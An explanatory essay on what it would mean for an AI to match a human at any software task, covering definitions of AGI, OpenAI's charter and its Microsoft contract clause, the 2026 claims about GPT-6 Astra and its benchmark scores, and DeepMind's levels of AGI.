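# Artificial general intelligence as a performance threshold: what it would mean for an AI to match a human at any software task

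## What "any software task" and "match a human" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs as well as people across a very wide range of tasks. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for machines that could replace a human brain in essentially any industrial or military operation. The AI researcher Shane Legg independently suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel, a former employer who needed a book title. Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Legg and colleagues date it to 2001.

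Gubrud's criterion was whether machines could replace people in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain. Most later definitions are also based on what a system does rather than how it works inside. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, takes this approach explicitly because it lets researchers test a system without first settling how it works. However, someone then has to specify which tasks to test and which humans to compare the system with.

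"Software task" can mean a coding task or, more broadly, a computer task. A coding task is work on software itself, such as writing, debugging, testing or maintaining a program. A computer task is any work that a person can do entirely through a computer, from bookkeeping to research. Every coding task is also a computer task, but an AI could match programmers at coding and still be poor at bookkeeping.

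Both readings leave out physical work, which early ideas of a thinking machine included. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine that would "grease a car" and "have a fight". Robots kept struggling to handle objects, and according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the usual meaning of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks and then to what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that measures AI capabilities, uses a demanding version of the broad reading, in which the AI must automate nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months.

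AI agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* describes how current agents work in ordinary desktop and web programs by clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name can analyse scientific data, build a website and check that its features work, and install software and troubleshoot what appears on the screen.

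### Six choices behind a verdict

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The conditions can be divided into four parameters, for a total of six: how reliable the AI must be, at what cost and speed it must work, how much context it has (what a worker already knows about a project before starting), and what supporting software or human help it gets.

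In a hypothetical case, an online shop's payment system sometimes charges a customer twice because it resends the charge whenever the bank is slow to reply. An AI agent gets the bug report and the code. Over many trials, it fixes the bug correctly in eight out of ten attempts, and each attempt takes twenty minutes and costs $15. Whether the agent matches a human at this task depends greatly on what "any software task" and "match a human" mean.

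That depends first on what the task is. If the task is only to fix the code that charges customers twice, the record just given applies. But someone at the shop also has to find the customers who paid twice, refund them, answer their emails and choose a quiet hour to release the fix, and the agent's record covers none of that work. Even a careful definition, such as Google DeepMind's 2023 proposal for grading AI systems by level, can leave the choice of tasks open. Scientific American notes that the proposal does not specify which tasks to use, or how many separate a narrow system from a general one.

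Whether the agent matches a human also depends on which human it is compared with. A typical adult cannot repair payment software at all, so the agent outperforms them with its first successful repair. A competent contractor who has never seen the code might do about as well as the agent. An engineer who has maintained the system for years almost never gets such a repair wrong, and so does better than the agent.

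Published definitions differ just as widely in the standard they set. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample is sensible for tests of memory or attention, where everyone gets some score, but nearly useless for a trade most people have never learned. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), collects definitions that range from a typical human in most professions to the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The research group Epoch AI used its own employees as the standard, and none of the six models covered in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) met it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human" as a comparison class altogether, because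 people differ so much in schooling, culture and tools.

Reliability is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A system that succeeds eight times in ten meets a standard of "more often than not", but not one that allows only one bad repair in a hundred. A single success does not show which standard a system meets. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) therefore uses the word "reliability" only for repeated attempts under fixed conditions, and Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results on the same task, particularly one with many steps.

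Steps matter because errors compound. Suppose the whole job, from reading the first complaint to sending the last refund, takes 20 steps. The agent does each one correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never gets the chance to correct one. The probability that it finishes the job is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

or about 36%. At 99% per step the figure rises to 82%. To finish 95% of such jobs, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

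This result depends mostly on the assumption that errors cannot be corrected. If the agent makes an error at a given step with probability $e$, and notices and repairs a fraction $c$ of its errors, the chance of finishing $n$ steps becomes $(1 - e(1-c))^n$. With $e = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, catching half the errors raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 60%, and catching nine in ten raises it to 90%. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people get through long work in much this way, by monitoring their progress and recovering from errors, even where they are weaker than a machine at the individual steps. A long job therefore partly tests the ability to notice mistakes, which a score for single steps does not measure.

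An agent's score also depends on how the tester counts nearly finished jobs. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a test of 108 long computer tasks, each with about 27 weighted checkpoints. One score gives credit only for completed tasks, and another averages the fraction of checkpoints passed. If every task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that passed 25 on each would get zero on the first score and 93% on the second. The difference would matter to the shop if the agent repaired the code but then refunded the wrong people.

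On cost and speed the invented agent looks excellent, since twenty minutes and $15 would beat almost any engineer. It can also trade one for reliability. If the shop's tests expose every bad repair, the agent can simply try again, and three independent attempts will include at least one good repair 99.2% of the time, for $45. If the tests miss the bad ones, extra attempts buy nothing. (Independence is generous as well. An agent that misreads the code in one attempt may well misread it in the next.)

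An agent can complete a task and still be much slower than a person. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the paper says should take a typical computer user under 30 seconds. A definition that counts only success would treat this as matching a human. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and scored higher than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75 minutes. Some definitions also include cost. The survey wording that Aguilera Briones cites requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers.

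Context alone can reverse the result of a comparison between an agent and an engineer. Suppose a former colleague deliberately made the payment system resend charges after an outage at the bank lost a day's orders. The engineer who maintains the system remembers this, so they keep the resending but make the bank ignore duplicates. An agent that knows only the bug report about duplicate charges may delete the resending and pass every test, but leave the system open to losing orders in another outage. If a note explained this history, the agent might do as well as the engineer.

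A test designer has to decide whether to supply the note. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to work from the same instructions. That is fair when both are newcomers, but it leaves out much of what makes an experienced employee valuable. They also observe that many current systems learn only during training or from material in their current context, so the agent may need the same note again next month.

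The harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, can also greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI must work out the rules and goals without instructions. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. The standard harness does let a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

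Burnell and colleagues would score the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. For the payment fault, access to the payment system's logs and to a safe copy for experiments could easily matter more than the choice of model.

Human help raises a similar difficulty. If an engineer reads every repair an AI makes and rejects the bad ones, the results are nearly perfect, but the engineer is still needed. This might count as a match under a definition based only on finished work, but it would not under definitions that require "unaided" machines or the "highly autonomous systems" of OpenAI's charter.

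### The word "any"

No programmer can do every software task. An engineer who maintains a payment system would probably fail at writing a graphics driver, and on the broad reading the tasks also include preparing a hospital's accounts and translating a contract. To "match a human" at "any software task" therefore cannot mean matching one person who does them all.

One response is to compare the AI with a single ordinary person on every task anyway. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets roughly this bar, using abilities that well-educated individuals frequently possess and explicitly not the combined knowledge and skill of all such people. This works for the cognitive abilities it measures. The bar is too low for software jobs, because a well-educated person with no training scores close to zero on most of them, so an AI passes by doing almost anything right.

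The other option is to let the human change with the task, so that the AI is compared with a payments engineer on payments and a compiler writer on compilers. Let $s(a,t)$ be the AI's success rate at task $t$, and $s(h,t)$ that of person $h$. The single-person reading keeps $h$ fixed and requires $s(a,t) \ge s(h,t)$ for every $t$. The specialist reading requires $s(a,t) \ge s(h_t,t)$ for every $t$, where $h_t$ is someone who does $t$ for a living. An AI could meet this standard without beating an ordinary professional at any task, and still have a wider range of skills than any human ever has. METR's "expert level" across the vast majority of non-physical work is a standard of this kind.

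Matching a whole workforce is a higher standard still. Programmers, testers, security staff and accountants built the payment system together over years, so if "software task" includes building such a system, the AI has to match a team. The comparison then also depends on speed, the number of workers and their ability to make the parts fit together. Copies of an AI may have an advantage here that comparing one AI with one person would not show. *Nanotechnology and International Security* noted that people could copy such machines without a 20-year education for each one, and set large numbers of them to work on a single large problem.

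Read literally, "any" also allows no exceptions, so a single task that the AI cannot do makes the claim false. Goertzel accepts that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and working definitions usually replace "any" with "most", "the vast majority" or "virtually all". How much this weakens the claim depends on which tasks the AI fails.

### Jaggedness

AI ability is jagged, meaning that AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look similar or easier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the everyday version, in which a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident but wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others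 that appeared similar.

People's abilities are uneven too, but others can usually guess the pattern. A manager who has seen an engineer fix the double charge will assume that the same engineer can change the wording on a button. That inference is weaker for an AI, so it is very hard to establish by testing that an AI can do "any" task. An AI that passed all 100 tasks in a random sample could still fail nearly 3% of all tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level, and test designers seldom choose tasks at random.

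*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) concludes that predictability should be the main concern, ahead of reliability, although reliability was the top worry among 81,000 users surveyed by the AI company Anthropic. This seems right for an employer, who can give people the tasks the AI predictably does badly, but predictability doesn't support the claim that the AI matches a human at every task.

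Some of the gaps come from the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but scored poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test setup. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. With a harness that retained the model's reasoning and compressed older material, Sol completed all six levels.

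Other gaps look more persistent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that people keep a real advantage in staying highly reliable over long tasks, handling genuine novelty, self-knowledge, learning from few examples and physical action, but that this advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. Novelty shows how fast the advantage can shrink. When ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set that preceded ARC-AGI-3, was released in 2025, leading systems scored under 5%, while 62% of human attempts succeeded.

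## OpenAI's definition, from its charter to the claims about GPT-6 Astra

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter setting out its mission and how it promised to pursue it. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nearly the same phrase went into a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft, and in September 2026 the definition was the obvious standard for judging claims that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra.

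The charter's standard is lower than "match a human at any software task" in one respect, because an AI that does "most" work can still fail at a great deal of it. It is higher in another, because the AI must "outperform" humans rather than equal them. The charter also covers all economically valuable work, including roofing and nursing, so an AI without a body cannot do some of the work that counts. But Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which leaves out physical work and counts equaling a human as success.

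### What the wording leaves open

"Most" requires some way of adding up different kinds of work. Give each kind of work $t$ a weight $w_t$, with weights that sum to 1. As before, $s(a,t)$ is the AI's success rate and $s(h_t,t)$ is the success rate of someone who does $t$ for a living. One way to write the charter's condition is

$$\sum_{t:\ s(a,t) > s(h_t,t)} w_t > \frac{1}{2}$$

where the sum covers only the work at which the AI does better. The charter gives no weights, and different weights can reverse the answer. Suppose the online shop with the double-charging fault divides its work into 100 tasks. An agent beats the staff at 60 of them, but these are short tasks that take up a fifth of the staff's hours. The agent outperforms people at most of the shop's tasks and at only 20% of its work by time.

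Whether an AI meets the charter's definition also depends heavily on how much work is physical. If computer tasks accounted for 60% of all wages, an AI confined to a computer would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of that work, measured by wages, to exceed half of the total. If they accounted for 40%, it could outperform every professional at every computer task and still not be AGI under the charter.

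"Outperform" is no clearer, since many firms would prefer an AI that did an accountant's job slightly worse for a hundredth of the price. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure such a standard without putting the system to work in the real world, and what to conclude if legal or ethical concerns slow its use. If a doctor had to sign every prescription, for example, real-world use would not show how well an AI could prescribe alone.

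Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objects to "economically valuable". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she calls it a value judgement, because wages, regulation and whatever societies choose to reward all affect what counts. It also puts productivity ahead of care and ethical judgement. Her point leads to a practical problem, because the weight given to each kind of work changes as AI improves. If AI translates almost everything for pennies, total spending on translation may collapse, and translation would then add very little to the value of the work AI does better. The work that people still do better would make up a growing share of total spending. Fixing the weights at 2018 wages would solve this, but the charter doesn't do so.

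OpenAI's *About* page describes AGI more loosely than the charter does, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. The charter's definition is at least about work, which people can observe.

The charter promises that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to forecast when another project would meet its inexact definition of AGI. OpenAI's more recent statements emphasize that definition less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new set of principles from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as more concerned with the present. In them, OpenAI expects periods when it will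 need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

### The contract with Microsoft

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion to support building AGI (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI planned to raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, according to statements collected in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The contract, which became public much later as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in TechYes, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026).

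The charter's definition uses the word "systems", while the contract's uses "a system". Ten specialised AIs that together covered most work might therefore satisfy the charter, but the contract seems to require a single system that can do all of that work.

VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would also decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover any system that qualified. OpenAI could thus end some of Microsoft's rights by applying a definition with no agreed test. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely.

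In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies had tied AGI to investor returns. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this added a condition to the charter wording, that the systems also had to generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. The figure came from documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The passage that Willison quotes refers to systems with the "ability" to generate these profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first.

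Profit is easier to count than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of ability. A company could make $100 billion from an AI that writes excellent advertisements and does little else. It could also build an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything and earn almost nothing, because rivals sell equally good ones cheaply. The profit condition did make it much harder to declare AGI early. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

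The process changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe a test for them to apply. Microsoft would now keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came earlier. But if the panel confirmed AGI, that could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030, and it would end the agreement under which OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft. Reuters puts that share at about 20%, so OpenAI still had a strong reason to want the panel to confirm AGI.

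A panel removes the conflict of interest but doesn't make the definition clearer. Reuters compares the problem with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of hurricanes and floods to investors. Vague terms in early bonds led to long disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and newer bonds rely on facts such as the wind speed at a given place. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a score on a named test, which would be easy to check, but the developer could train its models for the test. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismisses AGI claims of this kind as "senseless benchmark hacking" and would look instead for world economic growth of 10%.

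In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. Two months later they stopped tying the terms of their deal to AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, which is a fair inference because the terms that had depended on AGI now have dates or no longer exist. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account of its governance, no longer assigns anyone to decide when it has attained AGI.

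AGI may still be a condition in another deal, Amazon's agreement to invest in OpenAI in stages. GeekWire found that Amazon's filings describe a "Mandatory Funding Event" that would require Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days, but the filings black out the definition of this event. Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's money could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. Altman has said that OpenAI is not doing new deals that stop when it reaches AGI, but under the reported terms, reaching AGI could trigger a payment from Amazon.

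### What Altman, Brockman and Huang asserted

In late August 2026 Altman told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but that before the end of the year it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis of the claims, reports this alongside an estimate from Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, that OpenAI had come 80% of the way to AGI.

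Altman predicted that OpenAI would have a system inside the company that he would call AGI. He did not promise that customers would have it by then, or that it would meet the charter's definition. His use of the word has also shifted. Reuters reports that on a podcast in late 2025 he said "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. According to The Decoder, a related goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, is also loosely defined, and Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plan to "define what that means" when they get there.

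Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on September 3, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. "Welcome to the AGI era," he told reporters at a briefing. When one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered, according to Huxiu, that the term no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept.

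His other remarks were softer. Information Age quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." These remarks express a personal belief that AGI has arrived and do not amount to a declaration by OpenAI, which does not appear to have made one since. Six months earlier, a formal yes to the reporter's question would have started the process that could end OpenAI's revenue payments.

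Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, made the least guarded claim, writing on social media on September 7 that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Altman, meanwhile, called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term" on another podcast.

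### Astra's scores on computer work

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published its comparison on September 10. The claims came without a definition, so the society compared Astra's results with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, and no direct results for Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

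Some older proposals could not settle the question for a software system. The Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Nilsson's Employment Test is much closer to OpenAI's charter because it tests whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do.

Four results from Astra's launch come closest to the work that the charter has in mind. OSWorld 2.0 is the set of long desktop and web tasks described earlier. AutomationBench gives an agent business processes to carry out, Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives it technical jobs to finish through a command line, and Agents' Last Exam sets long pieces of professional work on a computer. OpenAI published these scores for Astra, its own previous model and the models of its rival Anthropic:

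| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline tasks, partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |

Astra leads on all four tests, and its AutomationBench score is more than double its predecessor's. But OpenAI gives no human score for any of them, so the table can't show whether Astra outperforms people. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be better than human if experienced office staff scored 30% under the same conditions, but far below human if they scored 95%.

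The OSWorld figure is a partial-credit score, so Astra fully completed at most 72.6% of the tasks, and probably a good deal fewer. OpenAI also reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it acts), so a customer who uses one setting for everything may get worse results.

If Astra counts as AGI because of its broad competence, it's hard to see why it should be the only model that does. Claude Fable 5.1 was only about two points behind Astra on Terminal-Bench. In OpenAI's own table, it led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication, which is another reason not to rely on small differences. One change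 lowered Fable 5.1's score on a hard mathematics test from 87.8% to 78%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, has a human baseline, which the four work tests lack. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to need only very basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, so that having read the whole internet gives little advantage.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. An AI that needs more actions than this has learned the game less efficiently. The standard is clear but modest, since it compares the AI with a typical successful player.

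With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. Astra played by translating each game into its own algebra-like notation, with short codes for the objects, their positions and its plans.

Astra was still far more expensive than people. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, which would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts at that rate.

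Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness, because the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only its notes and has to rediscover anything important it left out of them.

In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none", and finished about 3.7 times faster overall. Much of the difference in Astra's standard harness scores was therefore probably due to how well it took notes.

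ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI answers that its own settings are closer to how people use the model and do not target this test. OpenAI's position seems stronger for comparing Astra with a person, because nobody wiped the human players' memories after each move. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies. It was also a big advance on GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web regards it as the result that the test supports.

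Neither score would settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, an idea from its co-founder François Chollet. A system that fails at simple games lacks that ability, so a low score counts against it. A perfect score shows only that the system can learn this kind of game. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action always has the same effect, whereas a new job can involve colleagues who disagree about what they want. ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and co-founder Mike Knoop later said of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

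Other models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. These scores probably used the companies' own adapters, since *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% rather than 62.7%. If a near-perfect score were proof of AGI, three companies would have built it within about ten weeks. Some models still scored far lower, including xAI's Grok 4.7 at about 10% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at under 6%.

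### Critics and defenders

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. This is a good argument against the claim that Astra can match a human at "any" task, but a weak one against the claim that it meets the charter's definition. Employers don't pay for most of what eight-year-olds can do, and the charter's word "most" allows many embarrassing failures.

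Johnson raises a more fundamental objection. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition of the term is stable enough to judge it against. In her view, a high score on a test shows strong performance on that test, but can't show that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence. However, if the term is too unstable to support Huang's claim, it is also too unstable to support a confident denial of it.

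Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, responded to Huang with a more concrete test. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had earlier agreed on ten tasks for a bet about AI's abilities at the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and turning published mathematical proofs into a computer-checkable form. The main software task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The most ambitious tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. According to AGI Society, success at eight or more tasks would be strong evidence that an AI's intelligence is general.

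The list's great advantage over any single benchmark is its range. Its weakness as a test of matching humans is that three of the ten tasks are beyond almost everyone. Passing requires eight, so an AI that did the other seven would still have to do one at the level of a major prize. Even a remarkable person, such as a competent programmer who can also write a good legal brief, would fall far short of eight.

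By contrast, the engineers who write the newsletter Latent Space had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) on practical work. They concluded that Astra belongs to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". It trained models, labelled data, debugged whole systems and managed 20 to 50 other agents at once. They estimated that a single agent costs about $6 an hour to run, and compared its work with a junior engineer's.

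This is better evidence about actual work than most benchmark scores, but it supports a narrower claim than Brockman's. Latent Space says it isn't qualified to judge whether AGI has arrived. Its writers also chose the test projects themselves, gave no count of failures, and had no human do the same jobs for comparison. One commenter suggested measuring the cost of reliably completed work, including the time people spend checking it. At $6 an hour, a day of Astra's work could easily cost less than an hour of an engineer's checking.

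Huxiu raises a related doubt about the favourable reports in general, because nearly all of them came from people with early access or a partnership with OpenAI, and OpenAI had edited its demonstration clips, cutting one from almost three minutes to 15 seconds. The article also notes that Astra's time horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Its weaker argument is that people would have stopped disagreeing if AI had crossed the threshold. The same article describes four incompatible definitions of AGI, and people who use different definitions could keep disagreeing about any system, however capable.

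Some of the people who made the term popular disagree in much the same way. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. He treats generality as separate from skill. Those models were clumsy, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at only a narrow task. On this view Astra is certainly AGI, but so were models that could barely hold a conversation, so calling a system AGI doesn't imply that it can match people at work.

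Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness sets a much higher bar. He argues that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He means this as a reason for doubt, but under the charter, doing an expert's work as well and much faster could count as outperforming the expert.

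### Whether an unreleased model's feats count

Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then translated it into a computer-checkable form and verified it. AGI Society considers the result relevant to what OpenAI is building but warns against crediting it to Astra, because a group of systems may have abilities that no single one of them has.

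Huang's claim was about a particular model that people could use, and so was Brockman's suggestion that AGI might date from "this model". The proposed proof does not directly support either. It is relevant to Altman's August prediction, which was about an internal system, but one mathematical proof, however difficult, is little evidence of whether that system can handle invoices or run a software project.

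The charter defines AGI using the plural "systems", so two models could meet the definition together even if neither does alone. Suppose one model outperforms people at 30% of economically valuable work and a second model at a different 30%. Neither is close to "most", but together they cover 60%. A company that owned both would have to send each job to the right model and get the two to cooperate on jobs that need both. If it automated this, the combination would be what the 2019 contract called "a highly autonomous system", and the company could test it as one. If an employee had to choose the model for every job, the combination would be hard to call "highly autonomous".

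## Scoring an AI against human abilities: DeepMind's levels and the ten-ability AGI score

Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, an AI either is AGI or isn't, so the definition can't show how far an AI falls short. Two groups of researchers have proposed grades instead. Google DeepMind's levels compare an AI with people who already have the relevant skill. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed a percentage score based on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people.

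### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. In their view, a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it works, and should cover both the range of its tasks and how well it does them. It should leave out physical tasks. It should count abilities the system has even if nobody has put it to work, and use tasks that people value in real life. It should also define stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single endpoint.

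Their grid separates narrow systems, which do a clearly limited set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It also has six levels of performance:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | An online service that passes tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
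| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The percentiles rank an AI only against people who have the relevant skill. Its written English is compared with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English, and its repair of a payment system with repairs by people who can do such work. Let $F_t(x)$ be the share of people skilled at task $t$ who perform no better than $x$. An AI with performance $x$ is Competent at the task if $F_t(x) \ge 0.5$ and Expert if $F_t(x) \ge 0.9$.

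An AI's percentile among humans can be very different from its success rate. If the median engineer repairs only 40% of a difficult class of faults, an AI that also repairs 40% is Competent at it, even though it usually fails. On an easier repair that the median engineer almost never gets wrong, an AI that succeeds 95% of the time may still fall below Competent. The percentile also depends on how skilled people are at the time of the test, so the same AI could lose a level if people improved.

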